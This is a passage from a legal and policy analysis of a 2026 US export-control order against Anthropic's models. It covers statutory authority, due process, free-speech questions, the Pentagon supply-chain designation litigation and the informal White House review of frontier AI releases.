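Most of the model's answers are not controlled exports. A recipe or a cover letter is not controlled technology, and an answer to an American in Ohio is not an export. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. The outcome of the factual dispute about the Amazon jailbreak would then also decide the legal question.

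Harvard Law Review raises two further objections. First, Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models and did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. An order based on outputs could have required a licence for foreigners' cybersecurity requests without covering the recipes. Second, a model's answer does not exist until someone requests it. BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, so the chance that a model will one day produce controlled information may not count as one.

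In practice, the order stopped **remote use**, where its legal support is weakest. When an engineer in Lyon sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the engineer receives only an answer, not the weights, design or source code. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. An agency may change its interpretation, but BIS had not announced a new one before applying it to Anthropic.

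The government's best response involves distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can rebuild much of what a model can do from enough of its answers, selling those answers begins to look like transferring the technology.

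Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can reconstruct approximate source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering source code is not enough for a release, the possibility of distillation should not be either. The comparison is imperfect, because sending object code abroad does count as an export. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so the risk is a reason to watch for accounts that send that many and a poor reason to stop the engineer in Lyon from asking one question.

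Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's case from an export lawyer's point of view. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology, a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control, and in an emergency it is prudent to stop the deemed export first and argue about technical details later. That would justify acting quickly against an export, but it doesn't help decide whether remote use of a model is an export.

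Lutnick required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models. If answering a foreigner's question is none of these, Anthropic could have left the models running without breaking the order. But Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and few companies would risk prosecution to find out whether that reading was correct.

The government might have had a stronger case under a power over services. The 2021 rule on military intelligence also restricts certain activities of US persons, separately from exports, and running a model for the GRU could well be such an activity. But the rule would have covered only services Anthropic provided to the users it describes, and accounts of the letter do not mention the rule.

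Sanctions law also covers services, and Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based ones. The Treasury Department administers these sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and one of Anthropic's customers has argued that this category includes Fable 5.

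The sanctions statute's list of exceptions bars restrictions on informational materials. The export regulations generally have no such limit, as Harvard Law Review says, but Lutnick cited section 4817, which the Commerce Secretary may not use against technology described in that list. If a model or its answers are informational materials, one of Lutnick's two grounds fails.

### The Remote Access Security Act

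Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would fill the gap by amending the 2018 Act so that export controls cover remote access. Congress Docket's summary describes remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. Mayer Brown described it as still pending on 30 June, the day the government lifted the order.

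The bill suggests that legislators doubted BIS already had the power to control remote access, since people do not usually ask for a power they think they have. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators think BIS needs more authority over such access. Rozenshtein likewise writes that the House felt the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software.

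This is useful evidence, but courts have reason to be careful with it. A bill that has passed one chamber is not law, and members sometimes vote for a bill only to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. Senator McCormick's office announced the Senate version in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) and said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, which leaves room to argue that the Act addresses it implicitly.

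The advisory opinions are stronger evidence against the government than the bill is, because they are BIS's own statements about the law as it stood. The bill mostly confirms that many legislators understood the law the same way. Even if it had been in force, the bill would not have fixed every problem with the June order. BIS would still have had to show that the models were controlled items and that it had a valid reason to require a licence for all foreign users.

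### Did the government skip a required process?

Section 4817 sets out two steps. First, the president must run an interagency process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must include a public notice and comment period.

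The Commerce Secretary may then control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up the interagency process. The Secretary may do so by publishing regulations or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An is-informed letter can therefore replace a published regulation, but on the most natural reading, the technology must still be identified through the interagency process first.

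Four House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their second question was whether the department had completed the interagency and public process before it identified the models and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. They cited the wrong part of section 4817, the one on how strict a control should be, but their point holds under the correct part.

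Even the part of the statute they cited by mistake weighs against the order. It requires the Secretary, when deciding how strict a control should be, to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The order put a bank in Toronto under the same licence requirement as one in Moscow, so there is little sign that either factor was considered.

The government's only public answer came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the order needed no interagency review. According to S&P Global, he said officials don't "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for an is-informed letter as for a licence. But the House members had asked how the models came to be an identified technology, not how licence applications are reviewed, and his answer does not address their question.

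A government lawyer could make the stronger argument that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be of little use if officials had to collect public comments before sending a letter. The concern about speed is fair, but under the statute, officials identify technologies, which they can do in advance and in broad terms. If BIS had gone through that process in 2025 for frontier models with advanced hacking abilities, Lutnick could have sent a letter about a particular model in an afternoon. Accounts of the letter do not mention an earlier identification.

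The government could also drop section 4817 and defend the order under the military-intelligence rule alone, which requires no interagency process or public comment. But that rule covers a short list of countries, and the order was worldwide. Section 4817 suits a worldwide order better because it has no list of target countries, but it requires a process that seems not to have happened. Lutnick needed authority to act worldwide without that process, and citing the two provisions together does not provide it.

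### Unanswered questions from Congress

The House members also asked for a full list of the powers the department was relying on and the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use. They asked what criteria the department would apply to a licence application, and whether it had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to. They also asked whether it would use public rulemaking if it meant to control frontier models generally.

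There appears to be no public reply. Lutnick's 26 June letter to Anthropic narrowed the order but did not explain its legal basis, and Reddie points out that Lutnick wrote the exemptions to cover "deemed exports". The department was therefore still treating access to a model as an export and had not said why.

On 3 August, more than six weeks after the House letter, five Democratic senators were still asking which legal authorities the administration "intends to invoke" for restrictions on models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked whether the administration will use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. Unlike the House members, the senators asked what authority officials have when they tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative, and how officials record such demands.

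That concern fits what happened in June. Anthropic retrained a safeguard and made several promises to the government while its models were under a licence requirement. If the department had no power to impose the requirement, it obtained those changes with a threat it could not lawfully carry out. Anthropic never asked a court to decide whether the department had that power. A customer sued, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

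### A plausible power and an intended one

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called its legal basis "facially plausible", meaning plausible before the details are examined. He had not yet seen which provisions Lutnick cited. The details have since mostly weakened the government's case, because the cited rule concerns a short list of countries and the cited statute sets out a process to follow.

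Still, the order's novelty alone should not count against it. Congress wrote the 2018 Act to cover technologies that did not yet exist. The Act's statement of policy calls on officials to regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A judge who read those words broadly might conclude that Congress was concerned with foreigners gaining a dangerous capability, whether by download or by subscription.

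But the same statement of policy uses the word "release", and it calls for officials to identify technologies with the help of the whole government, industry and academia. Congress left open which technologies would need control but said how officials should decide. In June a few officials made that decision in a day, about a product that the government had helped to test. If a court read "release" broadly enough to uphold the order, the order would be lawful but would still do badly on the test of authority, because it would be hard to maintain that Congress had chosen to give the Commerce Secretary this decision on these terms.

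Export law also does not give the Commerce Secretary a general power to withdraw a product from Americans, even if Lutnick's goal was to take the models offline, as a US official told Axios. The order cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not tell American users from others. A developer that checked passports could have obeyed the same order and kept serving every American customer, including any who meant to use the jailbreak.

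When Congress has wanted officials to be able to pull a dangerous product from the domestic market, it has explicitly given them that power. The drug and pesticide statutes specify which official may act, what danger must exist and what hearing must follow. The 2018 Act has no such provisions for a product used within the United States, because Congress wrote it to control what foreigners receive.

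## What hearing is a company owed, and what can courts review?

The 2018 export control Act does not require a hearing before BIS sends a company an is-informed letter. If Anthropic had a right to a hearing in June, that right came from the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without "due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people.

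Due process usually requires officials to tell a company what they plan to do and why, and to let it answer before they act. Judges decide how much procedure a case needs using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. They weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake that better procedure would prevent, and the government's reasons for not offering more. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

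A company must first show that it lost something the Constitution protects, and it is not obvious that the ability to export qualifies. In a 1904 case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The government could therefore argue that Anthropic lost only a privilege. Anthropic could reply that it also lost its American customers, a loss that was reportedly intended.

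### When may officials act first?

Officials may act before a hearing if a warning would defeat the purpose of acting. Lin gives the example of a suspected terrorist group, which would move its money if it knew the Treasury was about to freeze it. Unless they have a specific need for speed, officials who want to label an organisation a security risk must first notify it, show it the unclassified material they rely on and let it reply, at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

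In June officials could plausibly claim urgency, because an attacker who learned Amazon's technique on Friday could have used it over the weekend. But Anthropic had no reason to spread the technique, so warning it, unlike warning the terrorist group, risked only delay. Urgency could excuse a rushed exchange of phone calls on 12 June, but it is a poor excuse for giving no written reasons by the following week, when Anthropic's engineers were already meeting officials in Washington.

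Having some secret evidence may not excuse a government from disclosing the rest. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had argued its case to the committee without seeing the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but that the government could keep its classified evidence secret.

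Two years earlier, another appeals court had reviewed the Treasury's use of classified evidence in freezing the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon. The judges held that the Treasury should have tried to give the charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with security clearance see the file. The charity still lost on this point because the judges thought better procedure would not have changed the result.

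By these standards, officials should have given Anthropic the Amazon report and any unclassified test results within days. If the reported suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos also influenced the decision, even a one-sentence summary would have let Anthropic check its records and reply.

A restriction can stay in force even after a company wins a procedural challenge to it. Lin notes that in Hesai's case and two earlier ones, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and left the designations in force while officials corrected them. A court could likewise leave restrictions on a dangerous model in place, so a right to a hearing need not put the public at risk.

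### Thin evidence and official predictions

In January 2021 the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its founder had won a state award for helping to build socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March, reasoning that any consumer electronics company might invest in those technologies and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the award. He also doubted that national security was at stake, since the department had not used its power to list companies for almost twenty years. The department soon dropped the listing.

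TikTok did much worse in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a 2024 law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app to collect Americans' data. The Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and required only that Congress draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet taken any data. The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices decided the case without it.

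Xiaomi won because the department's facts did not support its conclusion, while TikTok lost a dispute about what might happen in the future. The June order resembles both cases. Amazon's finding was a fact that experts could check, and a judge could ask whether it was as serious as officials believed. The fear that Fable 5 had other, worse flaws was a prediction, and a judge would probably defer to officials if they had some evidence for it. But Congress wrote the TikTok law after years of investigation and negotiation, whereas Lutnick acted within a day of Jassy's call.

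### Which claims survive?

Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets US courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. Anthropic could not have done so in June, because the 2018 export control Act exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. A judge could not have struck down Lutnick's letter on that ground alone, even if the evidence for it was thin.

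A company can still bring constitutional claims when a law bars judicial review, because courts assume that Congress did not mean to block those claims unless it clearly said so. In the Ralls case, the law put the president's decision beyond judicial review, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure behind it.

A company can also claim that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted, but it must show more than that the official misread the law. Such a claim rarely succeeds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The clothing company Esquel made this claim after the Commerce Department restricted exports to one of its subsidiaries over alleged forced labour in China's Xinjiang region. Esquel lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2022 because it could not show an obvious violation.

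This high bar would have weakened Anthropic's best legal arguments. A judge who thought that using a model remotely is not an export might still have upheld Lutnick's reading because it was arguable. Anthropic would have had a better chance arguing that he skipped the process for identifying technologies, because the statute expressly sets out that step.

BIS rules generally let a company appeal to the Under Secretary, but the Under Secretary, Kessler, heads the bureau that sent the letter. The department withdrew the June order before any court ruled on the customer's lawsuit.

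### Is a model protected speech?

The First Amendment protects speech, including some software. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects the algorithms that developers write to train and run a model, but not the model's weights. Both work for AI safety organisations and favour restricting dangerous models, so their conclusion about weights suits the policy they want.

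Their main precedent is a 1990s dispute over export controls. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 an appeals panel sided with Bernstein and treated source code, which people can read, as expression. It did not extend protection to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because engineers do not discuss trillions of parameters one by one. They add that the Bernstein ruling does not bind other courts.

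The comparison has a weakness, because nobody can read the groove of a vinyl record either, yet a government that banned the record would still be restricting music. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that describes the values the model should have, so the weights partly reflect the company's choices about what Claude will say. Mark and Scher acknowledge the argument that a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression.

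They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Readers have First Amendment rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. On that reasoning, the American users who lost Fable 5 in June might have had a better claim than Anthropic.

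The government can regulate code for what it does, even when the code is protected as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against posting it online, because the program also worked as a tool. Courts would probably treat working attack code the same way. Lutnick's order is harder to defend on that basis because it covered every answer the models could give.

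### Is barring a release a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government can justify a classic prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing AI research, only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The closest example is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit the magazine's freedom to publish. Six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information, the government dropped the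 case and the article appeared.

Warren reasoned much as one would when deciding whether to act on a small chance of an enormous loss. His reasoning supports restricting a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but gives much less support to a ban based on ordinary software flaws. The end of the case shows that a restraint loses its purpose once others can supply the same information. If Anthropic's tests were right, this was already true of the flaws Amazon found.

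Mark and Scher classify a licensing system for models as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow more readily if it has procedural safeguards. The best-known safeguards come from a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly and either license the film or go to court to justify a ban. If judges applied these rules to the June order, it would fail, because it had no deadline or published criteria and the 2018 Act blocked ordinary court review.

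Judges might well not apply the film safeguards. The government could argue that it was suspending a hacking tool that also happens to produce text. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not require those safeguards for park permits that did not depend on what people planned to say. If judges accepted the comparison, they would probably ask, as in the TikTok case, whether the order served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The government could meet the first part of that test, but it would have trouble showing that a worldwide ban on all uses met the second.

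### The Pentagon and the supply-chain label

Anthropic was already in court against the government when the June order arrived. Its contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself, and for mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions, kept those two and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

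On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that if Amodei didn't, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

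The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that open disagreement about a contract does not make a company an adversary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers had already told her that contractors could use Claude for other work.

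The government's written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had shown it their reasoning first. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not see one of the formal determinations until 19 March.

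The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, 2–1, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under a 2018 procurement law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. A dispute about Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether it would work when needed. The law lets officials delay notice in urgent cases, and Katsas held that the prompt notice and later chance to respond were enough.

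Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

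### Why the judges disagreed about motive

Lin and Katsas looked at largely the same events and disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas attributed its action to the contract dispute. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the department gave it a $200 million contract in 2025 and acted against it only when it refused the new terms. He gave little weight to Hegseth's insults.

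Lin attributed the designation to publicity. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be unusual if the government suspected Anthropic of sabotage. The government was also soon discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

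Each judge better explains part of what happened. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had refused in private, because Hegseth had tied his deadline to the contract. But a contract dispute does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin reviewed those wider measures, while Katsas reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The judges still disagree about whether the designation itself was retaliation.

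Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin left it free to do. It is a weaker justification for the June order, in which the government acted as a regulator and cut off other people's access. Katsas's ruling is therefore a weak precedent for such orders.

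### Hostile officials and spared rivals

Rozenshtein reports that in June Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. In February the government had complained that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude were too strict, but in June it complained that the company's safeguards were too weak. This change could be a sign that officials were looking for reasons to act against the company, or it could mean only that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have different jobs.

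There is evidence against retaliation too. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and Lutnick issued the order, not Hegseth. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model. The government also lifted the order after eighteen days, which would be surprising if it meant to punish Anthropic.

Suppose the danger was real and some officials were also hostile to the company. Their defenders can argue that an official's dislike of a company does not make its model safer. If a restaurant inspector with a grudge finds rats in the kitchen, the health department should still close it. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2018, when it upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite his hostile statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security reason. In the TikTok case, it upheld the law partly because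 Congress would have passed it over data collection alone, even if Congress's other reason was improper.

The opposing argument is that an official's hostility matters more when a danger has to be estimated, like the chance of a cyberattack, than when anyone can see it, like a rat. When evidence is incomplete, officials have to use their judgement, and hostility distorts it. A hostile official may sincerely estimate a 4% risk where a neutral one would estimate 1%. Judges defer to officials because they assume officials use their expertise honestly, so evidence of a grudge weakens the case for deference. Retaliation also harms people outside the dispute, because a company that has watched a rival suffer for criticising the government may keep quiet about dangers it finds in its own models.

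The second argument is stronger for a decision like the one in June, but it does not justify striking down every restriction tainted by hostility. Courts should ask, as they do in retaliation cases, whether officials would have taken the same action without the hostility. Lin put the burden of proving this on the government once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive. For an AI model, the most convincing proof would come from people who did not share the hostility, such as technical staff at CAISI who had recommended the same measure before any political official became involved. The government has published no such recommendation for the June order.

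Officials who restrict one company's model but not its rivals' can fairly say that they have to start somewhere, and that waiting until they can restrict every similar model would leave all of them available. Courts mostly accept this argument. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to single out one company whose size and Chinese ownership set it apart, and said that the government need not deal with a whole problem at once.

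Unequal treatment of AI models, however, affects safety as well as fairness, because restricting one model prevents little harm if a rival's model offers attackers the same help. Starting with one company makes sense only if officials then examine the others, and they should set a date for doing so. That examination might lead them to restrict more companies rather than lift the first company's restriction. Just Security suggested in June that the Commerce Department publish the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do to remove it, and how likely it was that other models had similar weaknesses. The department could have published this without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

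## Is government review of new models voluntary in practice?

Government review of new AI models before release is formally voluntary for American developers, but the largest have had little choice since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline after the company had declined to withdraw them. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a finished model because officials asked it to.

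### What Trump ordered on 2 June

In the spring Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump pulled a milder order hours before its signing ceremony over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, gives officials up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the order he pulled.

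Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only the cyber capabilities of new models. A model that was very good at designing dangerous pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it. Officials were to build a classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model next. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

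The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that wants its partners to start on 31 October could hand the model to the government on 1 October, and the public would wait longer still. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage can last and no deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies. A 30-day review can therefore become a much longer delay without anyone departing from the order.

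Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. As another article in Just Security points out, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it, and he cited none.

The clause only bars officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. They keep every power they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June export controls "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". That is a reasonable complaint about policy, but Lutnick could send his letter to Anthropic without violating the executive order.

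### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a similar process before this one existed. It showed officials GPT-5.6 and its launch plans, and on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 organisations at the officials' request.

OpenAI's tests did not suggest an emergency. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the level OpenAI calls "Cyber Critical". OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day.

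Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the selection of customers as a matter of sharing names and getting feedback. Altman told his staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

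OpenAI objected that this kind of arrangement keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners, and said it should not become permanent. It agreed because it thought a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI expected that refusing would delay the full release even more.

On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the general release followed. The White House was legally correct that no permission "is required or granted", but OpenAI had still waited.

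The practice soon spread beyond one launch. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations got access to frontier models from both companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that this covered Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but their account matches what Altman told his staff and the list of approved organisations that Lutnick attached to his letter of 26 June.

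### A framework the public cannot read

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In early July they were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and access rules with the companies, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. The official gave no details. The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

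The White House's vetting plan exempts lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption is understandable if those models are too weak to reach the threshold, and it spares small developers a burden. But if it covers open models regardless of their capabilities, it leaves out the ones for which review before release matters most, because nobody can recall published weights.

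By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments. The public cannot tell whether a later model has gone through the review unless its developer says so.

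### The case for calling it licensing

Under de facto licensing, companies wait for official permission before selling a product even though no law requires it. Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the United States now has such a system, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created it and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. But he argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although Congress never gave them that job.

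Conner worries most about favouritism. With no public rules, officials could favour a party or company without outsiders noticing. For example, they could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold up one company's model while a rival backed by the president's family goes ahead. Nobody has reported anything of the kind.

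People on the right have reached conclusions similar to those of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, writes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the executive order was really setting up an involuntary approval system. His main complaint is that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge. Ball has an interest here because he has taken a job at OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, made the same complaint to Politico about an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS).

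In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favours regulating frontier AI, also calls the arrangement an ad hoc licensing regime. But he thinks some limits on access to the most advanced models are unavoidable, and he correctly predicted that the White House would let the models through after some delay. He also quotes Ball's remark that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the June dispute. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI did all the assessment that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later credited it with.

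Kessler gave the critics their best evidence at the House hearing in July. Representative Ami Bera asked what authority the government had to make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now knew what could follow if they ignored the executive order's process, because BIS has "tools at our disposal" to keep a model from spreading. His reply implies that a company may decline review, but that BIS may then restrict its model. HSF Kramer (2026) had already asked how voluntary the review could be after the export controls on Anthropic.

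The arrangement also lacks many of the protections that make ordinary licensing tolerable. A developer waiting for White House approval has no published criteria, no deadline and no way to appeal, whereas a restaurant owner applying for a liquor licence has all three.

### The case for an informal system

Officials have a reasonable defence, beginning with speed. Mythos arrived in April, and Congress has still passed no law on frontier models. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes voluntary frameworks as a way to try out rules while a technology is still changing, before making them binding. Liu's example is the cybersecurity framework that a federal standards agency wrote as voluntary guidance in 2014. Three years later federal agencies had to use it, their contractors began to follow it, and several states then gave companies that used it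 a defence in lawsuits over data breaches.

That history supports starting with a voluntary system, but the 2014 framework had features that are missing now. Anyone could read it, and companies could decide whether it was sensible before it became binding on anyone. An informal system can also stay informal for years if nobody plans what comes next. Liu describes the failure of the Obama administration's 2012 privacy principles, which were supposed to become law through a bill that found no sponsors in Congress.

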